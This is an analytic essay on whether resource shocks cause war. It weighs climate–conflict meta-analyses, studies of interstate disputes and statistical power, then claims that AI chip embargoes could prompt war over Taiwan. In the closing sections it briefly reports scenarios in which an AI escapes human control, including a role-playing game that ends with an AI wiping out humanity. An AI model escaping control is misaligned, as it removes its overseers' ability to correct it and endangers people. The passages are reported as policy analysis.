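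A more basic problem is that the test counts missing studies, when much of the selection may happen within studies. One researcher can run 80 regressions in an afternoon and publish the best, whereas 80 research teams would need years to produce 80 papers. The test also checks only whether the average would remain significant. Under the authors' assumptions, twenty copies leave it highly significant but reduce it by a quarter, and anyone using the estimate to judge a risk needs to know the size of the effect.

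In *Natural Resources and Conflict*, the size and sign of the median t-statistic depend on which estimates a reviewer keeps. Of the 922 estimates, 838 measure the abundance of a resource, and for these a positive t-statistic means that more of the resource goes with more conflict. The median is 1.13. Vesco and colleagues then narrowed the sample in stages. The median was 2.15 among significant estimates for major conflicts measured over periods shorter than five years. It fell to zero when they dropped studies with global samples, and to −0.95 when they also dropped estimates with lagged terms.

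A reviewer could therefore choose defensible rules and conclude either that abundance causes conflict or that abundance prevents it. The last group contains only 70 estimates, perhaps from a handful of articles, and applying the restrictions in a different order would change the figures at each stage. But a reviewer's choice of rules could change the conclusion in any literature where results vary this much. Vesco and colleagues found that scarcity and abundance were both associated with more conflict, and that the results for scarce farmland and vegetation depended on whether a study also controlled for climate. Only 84 of their estimates measure scarcity directly.

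### Which places get studied

Critics had long suspected that researchers choose places that are already violent or convenient to work in. Adams, Ide, Barnett and Detges (2018) tested this in *Sampling bias in climate–conflict research*, a systematic review of the literature. They found that research is concentrated in accessible countries that are already violent. This is known as a "streetlight effect", after the man who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. They also discussed the complaint that this sampling stigmatises some places as naturally prone to violence.

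How much this matters depends on the type of study. Suppose drought hits 100 of 200 districts, and war breaks out in five of the dry districts and five of the others. The risk of war is 5% either way, so drought has no effect on it. But a researcher who studies only the five dry districts that had wars, and describes how each war began, will have five convincing stories about drought and war, and will leave out the 95 dry districts that stayed at peace.

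The studies in the 2013 meta-analysis mostly avoid this mistake, because they compare violent years with peaceful ones in the same place. Choosing a violent country does not by itself bias such a comparison. But the average of these studies may not hold elsewhere. Suppose weather raises conflict by 10% per 1σ in the most violent fifth of countries and has no effect in the rest. The average across all countries is then 2%. If four-fifths of the studies cover the violent countries, the average across studies is 8%, which is four times too high for the world as a whole even if every study is accurate.

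Researchers make this worse by expressing the effect per 1σ as a percentage of the average level of conflict. That percentage can't be calculated for a country that had no conflict during the period. A study of one country that stayed peaceful through repeated droughts therefore couldn't be included in the pooled percentage, although it would be good evidence that droughts don't usually lead to war.

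More than half of the 41 articles covered in *Natural Resources and Conflict* use global samples. Of those on a single region or country, 85% concern Africa, and Vesco and colleagues suggest that the streetlight effect extends to research on resources generally. The global samples make this bias less severe than the 85% might suggest.

Evidence from outside Africa is mixed. Asia has more conflict per country than any other continent, but Wischnath and Buhaug (2014), in *On Climate Variability and Civil War in Asia*, found little evidence that year-to-year changes in climate were linked to civil conflict there. They suggested that results had been inconsistent partly because the correlation was fragile even in its usual setting, Africa since 1980. But the global El Niño study found an effect of about the same size when it left out Africa. It covered peaceful countries as well as violent ones,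 so the streetlight effect does not explain its result well.

*The impacts of climate variability on conflict risk in conflict-prone regions worldwide* used the same definitions and half-degree map squares everywhere for 2000 to 2019, and still found that effects varied between countries. This suggests that differences in method don't explain all of the variation in the literature. But the study covers only conflict-prone countries, so it can't show what happens in peaceful ones. Mandon similarly warns against using research on income shocks to recommend policies for countries outside the areas studied.

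### Why the estimate shrank

In the slides by Burke and colleagues, the estimated effect of heat on intergroup conflict is about half its earlier size, so the new studies must have found much smaller effects than the old ones. If the 21 estimates from 2013 are all among the 47 in the update and have not changed, at least 14 of the 26 new ones must be 5% or lower for the median to have fallen to 5%.

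Selection may have inflated the early results. The first studies of a new question often attract attention because they find large effects, and later studies tend to find smaller ones. The evidence from Africa fits this pattern, since the relationships of rainfall and temperature to conflict both weakened when researchers added later years. The gap between the median of 5% and the average of about 2.5% also fits if more precise studies find smaller effects, because imprecise studies exaggerate most when only significant results are published.

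Finer data could also have reduced the estimates. Burke and colleagues show in the 2024 paper that results depend on the scale of the data in space and time, and according to the slides, longer periods and more lags tend to produce larger effects. Studies of small areas over short periods may therefore miss part of the effect, for instance because fighting moves or breaks out later. They may also measure the local weather badly. If half the variance in a temperature record is random error, the estimated effect per 1σ will be about 71% of the true one, so a true effect of 10% would appear as about 7%. Error would have to make up three-quarters of the variance to reduce 10% to 5%. Bad weather data could therefore explain part of the fall but probably not all of it, though nobody knows how large the error is across the 47 studies.

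A third possibility is that the newer studies cover places or periods in which weather matters less. Geography alone probably can't explain the fall, because the estimate is low even in Africa, which supplied most of the early evidence. The slides cite a pooled estimate of 3% to 5% per 1σ from 20 African studies. The period could still matter, because Africa's economies grew quickly after 2000 and heat has less effect on conflict in its richer countries.

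Researchers could separate these explanations by repeating the early studies in the same places with the same methods. If selection is the cause, the effects should shrink when the original analysis is run on years outside the original data. If finer data are the cause, combining the map squares into countries should restore the larger effects. If rising incomes are the cause, the effects should have stayed large in places that remained poor. The weaker African results after 2002 are compatible with both selection and rising incomes, because incomes were rising in the same years that the new data cover.

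Selection probably accounts for part of the fall from 11% to 5%. Counting every climate measure in the studies available in 2013 would have lowered that year's median to 7.6%, which is more than half of the fall. For heat and intergroup conflict in the places that researchers have studied, 2.5% to 5% per 1σ is a better estimate than 11%. It could still be too high if journals continue to prefer positive results, or too low if poor local weather data make the effect look smaller than it is.

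## Does the evidence reach wars between states?

The range of 2.5% to 5% per 1σ describes conflict inside countries. Wars between states are not part of the average for "intergroup conflict" in the 2013 and 2015 meta-analyses, though the term is broad enough that a reader who sees one percentage for it may assume they are.

### What the averages contain

For each of their 60 studies, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2013), in *Quantifying the Influence of Climate on Human Conflict*, list the kind of conflict it measured. They describe only two as "transboundary". Bai and Kung studied rainfall and nomadic invasions of China between 220 and 1839, and Tol and Wagner studied Europe between 1500 and 1900. A few other historical studies measured "instability" or "violent conflict", which may include some wars between states. But the averages use only data from 1950 onward, and the 21 estimates behind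 the figure for intergroup conflict measure the following:

| Outcome | Number of estimates |
|---|---|
| Civil conflict | 12 |
| Riots, communal violence and land invasions | 5 |
| Changes of leader or political institutions | 4 |
| Wars or disputes between states | 0 |

The same economists updated the work in 2015 with 26 modern estimates. The additions included coups and killings by Mexican drug gangs, but still no conflicts between states. The 2024 update covers far more studies. In their column on it, Burke and colleagues discuss a Maoist rebellion, peasant revolts, ethnic conflict, and clashes between herders and farmers, all within countries.

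This gap exists partly because reviewers chose to leave out wars between states. Xie and colleagues covered only violence within states because, they said, earlier research suggests climate is less likely to cause conflict between states. One of the three works they cite for this is the study by Mach's panel of experts, which also left out wars between states. This judgment may be right, but repeating it adds no evidence for it.

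There are good reasons to expect hardship to affect wars between states differently from civil wars. A farmhand who loses his wages may join a rebellion, but wars between states don't usually begin that way, because governments decide to start them and already have armies. Hardship also weakens governments, which helps rebels but makes a foreign war harder to pay for. But a government in trouble may want to seize a neighbour's resources or distract its own public, and its weakness may tempt a neighbour to attack. Theory alone therefore doesn't settle whether hardship makes wars between states more or less likely.

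### Rainfall and disputes between pairs of states

Researchers who study conflict between states usually compare pairs of states year by year. They mostly count militarized interstate disputes rather than wars, because wars are so rare. *Trends and Triggers Redux* (Devlin and Hendrix, 2014) distinguishes two ways rainfall might affect these disputes. Trends are lasting features of the climate, such as low average rainfall, while triggers are short-term departures from normal.

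They found that disputes were more likely between pairs of states with low average rainfall, and between those whose rainfall varied a lot over the long run. But when both states had less rain than usual in the same year, disputes were less likely, which is the opposite of what the scarcity theory predicts.

The result for joint dry years deserves more weight than the result for dry climates. A dry pair of states in the Middle East differs from a wet pair in northern Europe in oil, borders and history as well as rain. Adding a constant for each pair to the model would remove all such permanent differences, but it would also remove the difference in average rainfall. A dry year is also closer to the shocks that the rest of this literature studies.

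Below-average rain in both states is a mild shock, though. If each state has below-average rain in half of all years, and their rainfall is unrelated, both will be dry in a quarter of years. If the correlation is 0.5, as it might be for neighbours, both will be dry in a third. The finding therefore mostly concerns ordinary dry years, and a drought severe enough to threaten a government could have a different effect.

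In *Climate Bones of Contention*, Schmidt, Lee and Mitchell studied an earlier stage of conflict, when one state makes a diplomatic claim to another's land, river or waters at sea. Fewer than half of all such claims ever lead to a militarized dispute. The researchers first tested whether the weather made new claims more likely, using 68,708 yearly observations of pairs of states in Europe and the Americas between 1901 and 2001. They then used 6,679 yearly observations of claims already under way to test whether the weather made a militarized dispute more likely.

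Weather had only a weak effect on whether states made new claims. Territorial claims were more common when the state making them had unusually wet or dry weather. Contrary to expectations, claims were less common when it was warmer than normal.

The results for militarized disputes over territory are more informative, because the analysis separates the challenger, which wants to change the status quo, from the target, which defends it. The coefficients imply the following changes in the odds of a militarized dispute, compared with a year of normal rainfall in both states:

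| Challenger's rainfall | Target's rainfall | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ above normal | Normal | +54% |
| 1σ below normal | Normal | −25% |
| Normal | 1σ below normal | +27% |
| 1σ above normal | 1σ below normal | +96% |
| 1σ below normal | 1σ below normal | −5% |

A dispute is most likely when the challenger has had plenty of rain and the target has had little. When both are dry, the two effects nearly cancel out. This fits Devlin and Hendrix's finding that shared dry years do not raise the risk, although both studies count militarized disputes and may include many of the same incidents.

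One explanation is that a challenger presses its claim when it is strong and its rival is weak. Another is that drought makes the target quicker to use force. Schmidt and colleagues favour the second explanation for their result on targets, but their outcome variable records only whether a dispute occurred in a given year, so we can't tell from the coefficients which state acted first. On either explanation, a shortage matters because it affects one side more than the other. A theory in which scarcity makes everyone more violent would predict the highest risk in the last row of the table.

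These results are fragile. The two analyses report 64 coefficients on weather, of which seven are significant at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about three. The listed controls also don't include a constant for each year. Over the twentieth century the world warmed while attitudes to taking territory changed, so the link between warmth and fewer claims may reflect that history instead of the weather. Lee, Mitchell and Schmidt call the findings mixed in their slides, but in the paper's abstract they conclude that greater deviations and volatility in climate raise the risk of both new claims and militarization. The coefficients support that conclusion better for rainfall than for temperature.

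Two older studies, which Schmidt and colleagues summarise, also have mixed results. Stalley (2003) found more militarized disputes where population was dense and soil had degraded, but no effect of water scarcity, fish stocks or general vulnerability to resource shortages. Gartzke (2012) found that global warming was associated with peace between states.

Gartzke's correlation between warming and less war is weak evidence that warming causes peace. Global temperature is the same for every pair of states in a given year, so there is no unaffected group for comparison. Including a constant for each year would remove the effect of temperature from the analysis, so an analyst has to leave those constants out and try to control for everything else that changed as the planet warmed, including wealth, trade, alliances and nuclear weapons. Any of these could have reduced war. The correlation is still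 a fair objection to the view that warming should already have visibly increased war.

### Shared rivers

Shared rivers are an obvious place to test whether a shortage of something vital is enough to make states fight. Egypt gets 90% of its fresh water from the Nile, according to Koubi, and fears that Ethiopia's Grand Renaissance Dam will leave it with less during droughts. India and Pakistan share the Indus, and Turkey, Syria and Iraq share the Euphrates and Tigris. All three river systems have been sources of tension.

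Yet Koubi finds that states have often cooperated over shared water, and that many have signed agreements to divide it. Tension is worse where a dry spell coincides with one state building dams unilaterally and the states have no effective system for managing the river together. Schmidt and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the literature, in which water scarcity makes militarized disputes more likely but rarely leads to war.

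They also cite work by Dinar suggesting that states are most likely to cooperate over water when it is moderately scarce. When water is plentiful, states have little reason to negotiate over it, and when there is almost none, there is little to divide. If so, a straight line fitted to the data would miss the pattern, and a study of moderately dry rivers could correctly reach the opposite conclusion from a study of extremely dry ones.

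The rivers analysis in *Climate Bones of Contention* is too imprecise to show whether more rain makes militarized disputes more or less likely. When rainfall is near normal, the coefficient on the challenger's rainfall is 1.293, with a standard error of 1.310. The 95% interval therefore allows an extra standard deviation of rain to cut the odds of a dispute by 72% or to multiply them by about 47.

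Schmidt and colleagues give two examples from South America. Bolivia made a claim against Chile over the Lauca River in 1939, after Bolivia's rainfall became more variable, and Chile made one against Bolivia over the Silala in 1999, in similar circumstances. Neither dispute became a war. The examples show how variable rainfall might prompt a government to make a claim, but not how often it does, because they leave out periods of variable rainfall that prompted no claim.

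A bargaining argument helps explain why governments usually don't fight over water. Suppose two states share a river worth 100 to whoever controls it. War would do damage worth 20 to each, and each has an even chance of winning. Fighting is then worth 50 − 20, or 30, to each on average. Both would therefore prefer any split between 30:70 and 70:30 to war, because each would get more than 30.

Now suppose a drought makes control of the river worth 200. Fighting is worth 100 − 20, or 80, to each side, so they could agree to any split between 80:120 and 120:80. The stakes have doubled, but the range of possible deals is still 40 wide, because it depends on the losses from fighting. Scarcity alone does not make agreement impossible in this model.

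If a dam will give the upstream state permanent control of the river, the downstream state may expect to be in a worse position in every later negotiation. It might then prefer to fight before the dam is finished, especially if it doesn't trust its neighbour's promises. The states may also disagree about who would win a war. On this account, the danger comes from shifts in power and lack of trust, which rainfall data don't capture. This also fits Koubi's emphasis on dams built without a neighbour's agreement.

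States can quarrel over newly available resources as well as shrinking ones. Koubi notes that melting Arctic ice is exposing new resources, and that Russia and Norway, which depend heavily on natural resources, have strong reasons to secure them.

### Cold periods and war before 1900

The strongest evidence that climate can contribute to war between societies comes from earlier centuries. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel include several studies linking unusually cold periods to conflict in Europe and China, and one by Zhang and colleagues (2007) covering the northern hemisphere between 1400 and 1900. They also chart temperatures in Europe over more than two thousand years. Cold periods tended to coincide with major instability, and the episodes marked on the chart include the Thirty Years' War.

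This seems to contradict the modern finding that heat raises violence. The proposed explanation is that the relationship is curved, so it is harmful for a cold climate to cool further or a warm one to warm further. Most modern studies cover places and periods on the warm side, so they measure only the rising part of the curve.

The historical results fit the scarcity theory better than many modern ones do. A hot year can lead to violence both by making people irritable and by spoiling their crops, and these effects are hard to separate. Psychologists including Leonard Berkowitz and Craig Anderson have suggested that uncomfortable cold can also make people hostile, but people can usually protect themselves from cold more easily than from heat. So if cold decades brought more war, lost harvests are the more plausible explanation.

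Bai and Kung's work on China comes closest to showing that shortage caused war between states. They found that nomadic peoples were more likely to invade settled China after periods of low rainfall. When pasture failed, herders had few other sources of food, and the farming society next door had stores of grain. Here again, the shock gave one side a reason to attack a neighbor that had what it lacked. But the nomadic peoples were not always states in the modern sense, so some of these invasions would not count as interstate wars today.

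Long historical series contain less information than their length suggests. Tol and Wagner's table entry covers 400 years by decade, which makes 40 observations. Cold decades tend to follow cold decades, and wars can last for decades or lead to other wars. If two series have correlations of ρ₁ and ρ₂ between one decade and the next, a common approximation for the number of independent observations is

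N × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) ÷ (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

If both correlations are 0.8, forty decades provide only about as much information as nine independent ones. A correlation between temperature and war would then have to exceed about 0.67 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with about 0.31 if all forty decades were independent. An analyst who ignores this will often find a significant correlation between two slow-moving series that are unrelated.

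Slow comparisons also have the weakness described earlier, that much else changes over several centuries. A study of one region has no unaffected region to show what would have happened without the cold. The Thirty Years' War took place in a cold period, but Europe was also divided between Catholic and Protestant rulers at the time.

Even if the historical link is causal, it may not apply today. Hsiang, Burke and Miguel argue that ancient collapses are still relevant because the societies involved were about as developed as many poor countries are now. That argument is reasonable for poor countries that depend on farming, but much weaker for industrial states, whose governments do not depend mainly on taxes from the harvest and can import food when crops fail. Several industrial states also have nuclear weapons, which make conquest far more dangerous than it was for early modern kings.

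The older evidence has the advantage of covering shocks that lasted for years or decades, while most modern studies examine a single unusual month or year. A government can often get through one bad harvest with reserves and loans, but not ten in a row. The historical studies are therefore a reason not to assume that a small response to a brief shortage implies a small response to a long one.

### How much forty wars can reveal

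None of the modern studies described here tests whether weather starts full-scale wars between states. Such a test would be difficult because, by the usual definition, only about 40 of these wars have begun since 1945.

Suppose that half of all years since then were shock years, by whatever definition, and half were normal. An analyst counts the wars that began in each and divides one number by the other to get the risk ratio. A ratio of 1 means that shocks make no difference, and 2 means that they double the risk. The precision of this estimate depends on the number of wars. If a and b are the numbers of wars in shock and normal years, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is

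√(1 ÷ a + 1 ÷ b)

If N wars divide about evenly, this is 2 ÷ √N. For an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true logarithm has to be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 for significance, plus 0.84 for the 80%). So the smallest ratio that the analyst can reliably detect is given by

ln(ratio) = 2.8 × 2 ÷ √N = 5.6 ÷ √N

| Number of outbreaks | Smallest reliably detectable ratio |
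|---|---|
| 20 | 3.5 |
| 40 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 1.75 |
| 555 | 1.27 |

The last row uses the number of conflicts in the 2026 El Niño study by Bagwell and colleagues. With that many conflicts, a researcher can reliably detect a 27% increase in risk. With 40 wars, the risk has to increase by about 140% to be detected as reliably.

Recent conflicts hardly change this. Uppsala University counted eight conflicts between states in 2025. Even if all eight were new wars with more than 1,000 deaths, the total would rise only to 48 and the detectable ratio would fall only to 2.2. Going back to the nineteenth century would add more wars, but states, weapons and economies were different then.

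Dividing the period since 1945 into hundreds of thousands of observations of pairs of states doesn't solve the problem either, because nearly all of them would be peaceful and there would still be only 40 wars. Some wars would also appear several times, once for each pair of opponents, and counting these repeats as separate wars would make the result look more precise than it is.

The formula is an approximation, and with so few events it slightly underestimates the ratio needed. In an exact test, at least 27 of the 40 wars would have to begin in shock years for the increase to be significant. The true ratio has to be about 2.6 to give an 80% chance of that result. If only one year in ten counts as a shock, the ratio has to be about 3.4, because few wars would begin in shock years by chance, so the comparison would rest on a handful of cases.

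A study like this would therefore often miss large effects. It would find no significant effect about half the time if shocks doubled the risk of war, and about four times out of five if they raised the risk by 50%.

Suppose the analyst finds 22 wars in shock years and 18 in normal ones. The estimated ratio is 1.22, with a 95% interval from about 0.66 to 2.28. This result is compatible with shocks reducing the risk of war by a third and with shocks more than doubling it, though someone could report it as "no significant link between climate and war".

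A significant result would mislead in a different way, by exaggerating the effect. The most even split that counts as a significant increase is 27 to 13, which is an increase of 108%. If the true increase were 10%, any study that found a significant increase would overstate it by a factor of more than ten. With data this sparse, a large reported effect of climate on interstate war should arouse suspicion even if the researchers made no mistakes.

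Far too few wars between states have happened to detect an effect of the size found for civil conflict. If temperatures follow a bell curve and shock years are the warmer half of all years, shock years are on average about 1.6σ warmer than the rest. An effect of 5% per 1σ would make war about 8% more likely in shock years than in normal ones. Detecting that reliably would take more than 5,000 wars. Modern civil conflict studies get around this problem partly by pooling many data sets and using finer differences in the weather, but pooling can't increase the number of wars between states.

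The same problem affects subjects that are easier to study. Among the studies in the 2013 analysis that found no significant effect, only one, on floods and storms, could rule out an increase of 10% per 1σ. The warning by Hsiang, Burke and Miguel about imprecise null results applies even more strongly to wars between states, where the data are too weak to either refute or support a link between scarcity and war.

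Counting militarized disputes instead of wars gives researchers many more events, but it doesn't measure how a shock affects the number of wars. That number depends on how many disputes begin and how many of them escalate, and a shock could affect the two differently. Suppose there are normally 100 disputes in a decade and 3% become wars. If a shock produces 120 disputes but makes governments more cautious, so that only 2.5% escalate, there will still be three wars, but a study of disputes would report a 20% increase in conflict. A shock could also lead to fewer disputes that are each more likely to escalate.

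A better test would borrow the design of the El Niño studies. Researchers could compare pairs of states in which El Niño hurts both, one or neither, and follow each pair through El Niño and La Niña years. That would separate the effects of shared shortages from those of one-sided ones. The pairs that El Niño does not affect would show how much disputes changed for other reasons. The test would work for disputes because they are fairly common, and researchers could separately check whether disputes that begin in bad years are more likely to escalate. Full-scale wars are so rare that the test could detect only very large effects on them.

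A null result is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. Suppose a reader thinks shocks are equally likely to have no effect on interstate war or to raise its risk by 50%. If a study of 40 wars then finds no significant difference, the reader's probability for the 50% increase should fall only from 50% to about 45%. If the reader had instead thought that no effect and a tripling of the risk were equally likely, the same result should lower the probability of a tripling from 50% to about 10%.

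## What is claimed about compute shocks and war

Wars between states are too rare for statistics to show whether shortages cause them. People who warn that losing AI chips could lead to war therefore argue from history, from theories about what governments want and, in one case, from a role-playing game. Most of them write that war "could" follow or has become more likely. None of the claims described here includes an estimate of how much a compute shock would raise the risk.

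Nearly all of these claims involve Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory. In 2022, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made over 92% of the world's advanced logic chips, the kind that AI systems need, according to *Semiconductors Are Not a Reason to Defend Taiwan* (McCallion, 2022).

### The comparison with Japan's oil

In August 1941 the United States stopped selling oil to Japan, and four months later Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. The political scientist Graham Allison applied this history to chips in 2020, after the US government moved to cut the Chinese company Huawei off from advanced semiconductors. In *Could Donald Trump’s War Against Huawei Trigger a Real War With China?* (The National Interest), he asked whether enforcing the ban could "become a twenty-first-century equivalent of the oil embargo" within five months. No war came in that time, but Allison had not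 forecast one.

Others repeated the comparison when the United States restricted chip sales to the whole of China in October 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Biden’s justified semiconductor restrictions bring a war with China closer* supported the restrictions, but its headline stated the danger as fact. A year later the investor Ray Dalio said that "Chips is like oil back then" (Pringle 2023, *Ray Dalio warns Biden’s chip ban is similar to the pre-WW2 oil sanctions*). An article in 19FortyFive concedes that China today is richer and more tied into world trade than Japan was in 1941, but argues that "the strategic logic of desperation hasn't been repealed by modernity".

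The argument has four steps:

1. One state cuts off something that another needs to remain powerful.
2. The second state's leaders expect their country to grow weaker from then on.
3. They see no deal that would restore the supply.
4. They attack while they still have the means to fight.

The upstream dam raised the same problem of shifting power. *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) summarises the political scientist Dale Copeland's general theory of this problem. He argues that trade keeps the peace only while leaders expect it to continue, and that a state that depends heavily on trade may start a war if it expects to lose access. If he is right, expecting future shortages could be more dangerous than having a shortage that everyone thinks is temporary.

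The history supports this argument less than it seems to. Japan had been at war in China since 1937, and the United States restricted exports because of that war. Hostility between Japan and the United States therefore preceded the embargo and could have led to war without it. Writers also choose this example because a war followed, which is the same mistake as studying only the dry districts that had wars.

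During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union for decades through an arrangement called CoCom, and the two sides never fought each other directly. But *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders may have tolerated the restrictions because they lost little.

Retaliation can also stop well short of war. In a 2020 War on the Rocks article, *The Chip Wars of the 21st Century*, Steve Blank suggested that China might respond to the Huawei ban by pressing TSMC to stop making chips for American companies. He wrote that "China might take drastic measures" only if negotiations failed.

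### A threat that has already been carried out

Pham and Scholten also think export controls make war over Taiwan more likely, but for a different reason. Making advanced chips requires machines, software and chemicals from several countries. For example, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. China would expect to lose access to all of these if it attacked Taiwan, which helps to deter it. Export controls impose part of that loss in peacetime and push China to develop substitutes, "diminishing the opportunity costs of escalation in the Taiwan Strait". This is the same reasoning as for the farmhand, who has less to lose by fighting when a drought lowers his wages.

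As an invented example, suppose taking Taiwan would be worth 60 to China's leaders, leaving aside its chip plants. They would lose 50 from the fighting and another 30 from being cut off from all foreign chips and chipmaking equipment. With trade flowing normally, war is worth 60 − 50 − 30, or −20, and peace is worth 0.

| Situation | Value of peace | Value of war |
|---|---|---|
| Normal trade | 0 | −20 |
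| A third of the supply cut off | −10 | −20 |
| The whole supply cut off | −30 | −20 |
| China no longer needs foreign supplies | 0 | +10 |

A total cut-off makes peace worse without making war better, because China has already lost the chips and that loss no longer counts against fighting. Under a partial cut-off, China still has something to lose, so peace remains the better choice. Even under a total embargo, if China's leaders saw a 50% chance that it would end, peace would be worth −15, which is again better than war. This fits Pham and Scholten's recommendation that the United States keep its controls narrow and state clearly what would end them.

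The last row worries them most. Their argument implies that the danger grows over years, as China replaces foreign suppliers, whereas the comparison with Japan implies that it is greatest soon after a cut-off, when the shortage is worst. A government that believed both would expect no safe period. It would also have conflicting reasons for action, since the comparison with Japan supports helping a rival escape its shortage, while their argument supports keeping it dependent.

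Pham and Scholten cite their own study, in which they found that trade still deters military conflict but that what states trade matters more than how much. That finding concerns trade in general, so it supports the first step of their argument better than the claim that chip controls are eroding peace. They acknowledge that an analyst who thinks war is likely soon might reasonably prefer to keep the technological lead that controls provide.

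Matthew Pottinger, a former US official, started from a similar idea but considered nearly the opposite policy. In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors* (2023), he asked whether the United States and its partners should restrict chipmaking tools more widely so that China would keep relying on imported chips. The two positions differ mainly on whether restrictions prolong or shorten China's dependence.

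### War to protect the supply

The United States could also be the country that loses its supply of chips. The American government might fight to restore the supply if China invaded or blockaded Taiwan, or it might promise in advance to do so. McCallion describes several commentators who treat chips as a reason to defend Taiwan. He rejects this reasoning because a war between the United States and China would do far more harm than any chip shortage. That is a good argument about what the United States should do, but governments sometimes fight wars that do them more harm than good.

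American dependence has grown since he wrote. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in September 2026, Sherry Hsiao argues in *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan* that the AI race has raised the island's importance more for Washington than for Beijing. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, relies on 150 suppliers in Taiwan for its next computing platform. Pham and Scholten expect the United States to become less willing to defend Taiwan if it can make enough chips at home. It remains unclear whether dependence makes war more likely overall, since a stronger American commitment might also deter China from attacking.

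*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a widely discussed paper on AI and war, also describes how a war could cause a compute shock. It reports that many analysts see "a double-digit probability that China will invade Taiwan in the next decade" and adds that an invasion "could severely disrupt the supply of AI chips". That probability is therefore not evidence that a compute shock causes war.

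A Chinese economist quoted by McCallion came closer than any of the American texts to saying that a loss would lead to an attack. The economist said in 2022 that if China faced sanctions like those on Russia, "we must seize TSMC". This was one economist's advice, not government policy. Also, Russia faced those sanctions because it had invaded Ukraine, and if China faced similar ones after attacking Taiwan, the war would already have begun.

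### Fear of a rival's lead

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a path to war that starts with a rival's gain. If one state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, others would fear either that state's domination or an AI that nobody could control. A frightened state would begin with espionage and secret sabotage, and could move on to open cyberattacks. It might then bomb data centres, although Hendrycks and colleagues think this is probably unnecessary, and in dire circumstances "may resort to *broader hostilities*".

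*Superintelligence Strategy* says that states "will act to disable threatening AI projects". It calls the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and expects it to deter states from seeking dominance. But it says only that the attacks "could" or "may" escalate.

In this account, the compute shock comes partway through the sequence of events, when one state disables another's data centres. The claim that a compute shock leads to war depends mostly on what the victim does next, but Hendrycks and colleagues say less about that than about the attacker's choices. They do recommend that states make clear in advance what they would do at each stage, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a larger attack. They also want data centres built far from cities.

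The historical examples given by Hendrycks and colleagues show more clearly that governments consider preventive attacks than that such attacks lead to war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell proposed nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials discussed crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place. The computer worm Stuxnet did sabotage Iran's nuclear enrichment, but this did not itself start a war. Hendrycks and colleagues also report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power used to build AI models and their scores on standard tests. This helps explain why states want chips, but it doesn't establish whether they would go to war over them.

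They don't conclude that a state cut off from chips might attack its rival's data centres to stop the gap in AI capabilities from widening. But a reader could infer this from their claims that superpowers "will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities" and that capabilities depend on compute. They recommend stricter enforcement of export controls, including against smuggling to China, and hope that China will come to guard its own chips as closely as nuclear material.

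The connection is more direct in the role-playing game. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers in Paris playing Intelligence Rising, in which teams compete to build AI that can do almost any task better than a person. The American team blocks all chip exports to China, and the moderator tells the players that this has raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The game's designers built their belief that powerful AI is near and dangerous into the rules, and they admit that the game is a flawed way to predict the future. The session ends when an AI escapes control and wipes out humanity, and TIME reports no invasion before then.

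Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, and others writing for it also concentrate on the race to build advanced AI. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection published with RAND, Miles Brundage writes that rapid progress in AI "may also precipitate a preemptive war", in which one state attacks to stop another from gaining an intolerable advantage. He also describes a war that automated systems start too fast for people to stop, a catastrophic biological or cyber attack, and an AI that escapes control. None of these crises begins with a loss of chips. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that faster progress could reduce the danger, because advanced AI could help governments predict how a rival would react.

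Two other RAND proposals would make losing compute less dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) think there are serious risks in a race driven by the belief that the first state to succeed will dominate the others. They want to make the systems that AI depends on more resilient to deter conflict. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, along with mutual restraint, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. If a country could quickly recover from an attack on its data centres, a rival would gain less by attacking them.

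These arguments and a theory of scarcity have different implications for a shortage that hits everyone. Suppose an earthquake destroyed most of the world's advanced chip plants. The risk of war would rise if scarcity itself caused wars, but it might fall if fear of a rival's lead caused them, because neither side could advance quickly. An embargo against one side would raise the risk under either theory.

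### Why chips may be a minor motive

McCallion argues that chips have little influence on whether China will attack Taiwan. He calls Taiwan's chip industry "a weak incentive" for an invasion, partly because the plants could not run for long without foreign supplies. He also thinks fear of losing chips is a weak deterrent, because China's leaders might accept enormous economic losses if they believed they would otherwise lose the chance of unification. If he is right on both points, a compute shock would have very little effect on China's decision.

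But he accepts part of the reasoning behind the oil comparison. He warns that further American efforts to deter China, such as a military build-up, could present it with "a closing window" and encourage it to attack before its position gets worse. If leaders think AI will decide the future military balance, a chip embargo could have the same effect, and it becomes harder to treat chips as a side issue.

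Hsiao also thinks China's aims are mainly political. In her words, its interest in unification exists "independent of and notwithstanding any rational economic benefit" from the island. She points out that Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign plants, including TSMC's, to make their advanced chips. A government that planned to conquer Taiwan for its chips would be unlikely to want its companies to stop using them. On Pham and Scholten's reasoning, however, the proposal is worrying, because China would have less to lose from a war if it no longer used TSMC.

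Public statements by Chinese and American leaders fit the political explanation better. According to Hsiao, when Xi Jinping warned Donald Trump of conflict in May 2026, he was speaking of the mishandling of "the Taiwan question", which is much older than the dispute over AI chips. Even Dalio named American support for Taiwan's independence, rather than chips, as the breaking point. He said it would be "the equivalent of a declaration of war" and that neither country wanted to fight. American officials described the chip restrictions as a way to stabilise relations, although Janet Yellen, then Treasury secretary, warned that fully separating the two economies would be "destabilizing for the world".

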